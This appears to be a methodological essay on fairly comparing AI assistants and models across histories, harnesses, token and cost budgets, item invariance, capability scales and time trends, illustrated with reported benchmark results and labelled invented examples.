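When each system works from its own history, A scores 80 and B scores 68, a lead of 12 points. When both work from the same history, A leads by 6 points on A's history and 2 on B's, an average of 4. The other 8 points come from the difference between the histories. Compared with B's history, A's history raises A's score by 10 points and B's by 6, an average of 8. A may ask clearer questions or leave tidier code, which would help any assistant that took over. A tester who used only replay would have missed this larger advantage, and one who used only self-generated histories would probably have credited it to A's memory.

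### A shared harness or each provider's own

Testers face the same choice with harnesses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used its standard harness and maximum reasoning effort for every model it ran on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest problems and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This comparison estimates the effect of changing the model while keeping the software the same.

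The testing company Artificial Analysis instead ranks coding agents in their makers' harnesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a tie at 67 points between Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A buyer choosing between those products needs this result, but one of them could have a better model and a worse harness. Running each model in both harnesses, where the software allows it, would separate the model's effect from the harness's, in the same way as the swapped histories. Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another.

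A provider's service may also use more than one model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5's safety filters passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks. A test of the service should count those answers, but a test of Fable 5 itself should report them separately because they could account for up to about eight percentage points of its success rate.

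### Matching the budget

Two systems can also differ in what they spend. A tester can hold any of four quantities equal, and each answers a different question.

| Held equal | What the comparison estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | How well each system chooses what to keep | Equal-sized stores can cost very different amounts to search |
| Tokens | What each system does with the same amount of text | Models divide text into tokens differently |
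| Cost | What a buyer gets for the money | Prices change |
| Elapsed time | What a waiting user gets | Speed depends on the provider's servers |

A full run of Artificial Analysis's main index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. For the price of one Fable 5 run, Opus 4.8 could have attempted every task twice, but the published scores don't show how well it would have done. By contrast, in OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in less time, with 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

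Running every model at maximum effort doesn't guarantee that each performs at its best. On a programming benchmark, Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort, 89.8% at high and 88.4% at maximum. The drop from high to maximum may be chance, but the extra effort produced no visible improvement.

#### An example in which the ranking reverses

Assistant A keeps its full history and rereads it for every attempt at a job, which takes 200,000 tokens. Each attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Assistant B reads short notes, so an attempt takes only 50,000 tokens. For 20% of jobs its notes lack a fact it needs and it always fails, and on the rest each attempt succeeds half the time. Both can run tests that show whether a job is done, and both retry until they succeed or run out of tokens. If attempts are independent, their success rates are:

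| Tokens per job | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 60% |
| 200,000 | 60% | 75% |
| 400,000 | 84% | 80% |
| 600,000 | 94% | 80% |

B leads at 200,000 tokens because it gets four attempts to A's one. By 400,000 tokens, A is ahead because more attempts can't supply the facts missing from B's notes. Testing at only one of these budgets would miss the change in ranking.

The tokens spent writing the notes count towards the budget, as with restart loss. If B spent 3 million tokens on them during the month and used the notes for 30 jobs, that adds 100,000 tokens to each job. At 200,000 tokens per job, B then has only two attempts left and ties with A at 60%.

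Comparing the systems at equal cost can reverse the order again. Providers charge less for cached text, which they have recently processed and kept ready. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2's input price as $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 if cached. Suppose 180,000 of A's 200,000 tokens are cached history, none of B's are cached, and output costs are negligible. Each attempt then costs about $0.20 for A and $0.40 for B. For $0.80, A gets four attempts and succeeds 97% of the time, while B gets two and succeeds 60% of the time.

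How systems rank can also depend on the length of the history. In EMemBench, LangMem scored higher than A-MEM (56.9% to 52.6%) in games that ended before the 200-step limit, but slightly lower (46.9% to 47.5%) in games that reached it. This apparent reversal is weak evidence because the second gap is small compared with the variation between random seeds, and the agents' own play helped determine which games were short. AgingBench set the number of sessions in advance, and its rankings still changed between session 8 and session 50.

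### When a score difference is comparable

Matched histories and budgets don't help if the test works differently for different systems. Measurement invariance means that systems of equal ability have the same chance of passing each item, whichever system takes the test and whenever it does so:

P(pass item i | ability, system, date) = P(pass item i | ability).

Suppose 20 of 100 test bugs involve a payments library that assistant A used during its month and B did not. A fixes 18 of those 20 and B fixes 12, while each fixes 48 of the other 80. A's total is 66 and B's is 60, but the whole gap comes from the library bugs. Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning. A developer who uses the library can count A's lead as real. Someone who wants to compare general debugging skill should report the 20 library bugs separately.

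*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) connects AI testing to item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. It distinguishes measuring a fixed ability from measuring one that follows a path over time, when the test itself may change it. The survey also describes how repeated tests can be made much shorter. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, software that chose each item based on earlier answers needed only about 31 items for 95% reliability. This method depends on invariance, meaning that item difficulties stay the same across the systems being tested. If an assistant's notes make some items easier for it, difficulties estimated from other models will give it the wrong ability score.

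Faulty items can change a ranking even when the systems haven't changed. Truong and colleagues report that after researchers removed the 8.8% of items flagged as invalid in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, moving it from ninth of eleven models to second. Removing items can't explain the whole increase, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed item, its score would have risen only to 80.9/91.2, or 88.7%, which would put it seventh. The revision may also have corrected the grading, which had rejected "$7.00" where it accepted "$7".

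### Putting different tests on a common scale

Two systems may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1.5 and difficulties of 1 and 2.5. A model that scores 82% on the easier benchmark has a capability of about 2.0. A model that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 2.5, so it is more capable despite its lower score.

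Benchmark difficulties are estimated from models that were tested on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

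The resulting capability estimates predict METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85), which is some evidence that the scale measures more than skill at particular tests. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The same overall score can therefore imply different capabilities for different developers' models, which violates measurement invariance. Some of the benchmark scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, which may contribute to the mismatch.

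A tester could use the same formula for assistants with memory by estimating each assistant's capability separately at each checkpoint. This would help compare declines from different starting points. If one assistant falls from 92% to 87% and another from 55% to 50%, both lose five percentage points, but on a benchmark with a slope of 1.5, the first has lost 0.36 units of capability and the second 0.13. This conversion is valid only if the benchmark's difficulty and slope stay the same as the assistants gain experience.

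### Why a rising frontier isn't a system improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to a continually updated collection of results. It fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra.

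Those five points separate two products from different companies. Like METR's doubling trend, the index compares successive releases and doesn't follow any deployed copy through a month of use. A model's score can also change when the model hasn't. In July, The Decoder reported index scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, the scores were 161.6 and 162.5, probably because new results had changed the fit.

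A frontier can rise while every system on it gets worse. In this invented example, a company releases an assistant every three months:

| Released in | Tested in January | Tested in April | Tested in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| April | | 66 | 63 |
| July | | | 72 |

The best score rises from 60 to 72, although each assistant loses a point for every month of use.

At least, that is one reading of the table. Let R be the month of release, U the months in use and T the calendar month. Since T = R + U, a model with a steady effect for each of them reduces to two terms:

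score = base + aR + bU + cT = base + (a + c)R + (b + c)U.

The scores determine a + c and b + c, which are 2 and −1 here, but not a, b and c separately. All three of these explanations fit the table exactly:

| Explanation | Later release, per month | Use, per month | Calendar, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants decline with use | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Use has no effect and grading gets stricter | +3 | 0 | −1 |
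| Assistants improve with use and the test gets harder | +4 | +1 | −2 |

More data of the same kind won't separate the effects, because the same identity holds for every new score. The tester needs outside information, such as a saved copy of the January assistant with its original notes and model. If the copy scores 60 again in July, the calendar effect is zero and the first explanation is right. A score of 54 would support the second, and 48 the third. A tester can also run 30 sessions in a single day, so that experience accumulates without the date changing. Without a saved copy or an experiment like this, the tester has to assume a value for one of the effects, for example by assuming that grading hasn't changed.

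The identity hides only steady trends. A sudden drop across every release would still stand out.

### Retired systems, leaked items and new graders

Providers eventually withdraw old models. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, so a one-year study that began at its release could finish before then. When a system is withdrawn during a study, the average score of the remaining systems can give a misleading picture of change. Suppose four systems score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each loses two points over a year. If the two weakest retire before the second test, the average rises from 65 to 73. Comparing only the two remaining systems with their own earlier scores gives the correct change of −2 here, but in real data the retired systems might have declined faster than the others.

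Individual copies also drop out of studies, often because their users gave up on them. If 100 copies start a study, 80 take the final test and 60 of those meet the standard, the success rate is 75% among the tested copies but could be from 60% to 80% among all 100. Reporting that range is safer than assuming the missing copies resembled the others. Before a system is retired, the tester should run it and its successor on the same items in the same week to link the old results to the new ones.

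Leaked test items mostly help models trained after the leak, so memorisation can look like progress between releases. An assistant with web access could also find a published answer and save it in its notes. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's exposure to older software flaws had affected its results on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. When old and new items can't come from one pool, evaluators can also give the new items to an older system to see how much harder or easier they are than the old ones.

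El Filali and Bedar point out that when a language model marks the answers, the evaluation inherits that model's biases and failures. If the judge model is due to be retired during a study, the old and new judges should both mark the same sample of archived answers before the switch. The tester should compare their marks separately for each assistant, because the new judge may be stricter about one assistant's style than the other's.

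### A minimum reporting set

Readers need at least the following to interpret a comparison of two assistants. The example entries are invented.

| Report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average performance of new copies after 30 sessions on web projects |
| System | Model snapshot, harness and memory software versions, effort setting, any fallback model |
| Histories | 40 self-generated histories per assistant, and 10 from each replayed to the other |
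| Budget | 100,000 to 600,000 tokens per job, including note-writing, with prices on the test date |
| Dates | Release, first session and every checkpoint |
| Items | 300 repeated and 100 new, with date of first publication and any known leaks |
| Grader | Test software for code; one judge model for explanations, with a sample marked by its replacement |
| Missing data | 3 of 80 copies lost, with reasons and the range of possible results |
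| Results | Each assistant's own change, the gap between assistants, and margins of error for both |

Researchers should also publish the result for every item, so that others can check whether particular items favoured one assistant and recalculate the comparison without them. Many benchmarks don't release item results, so Ho and colleagues had to work from benchmark averages.
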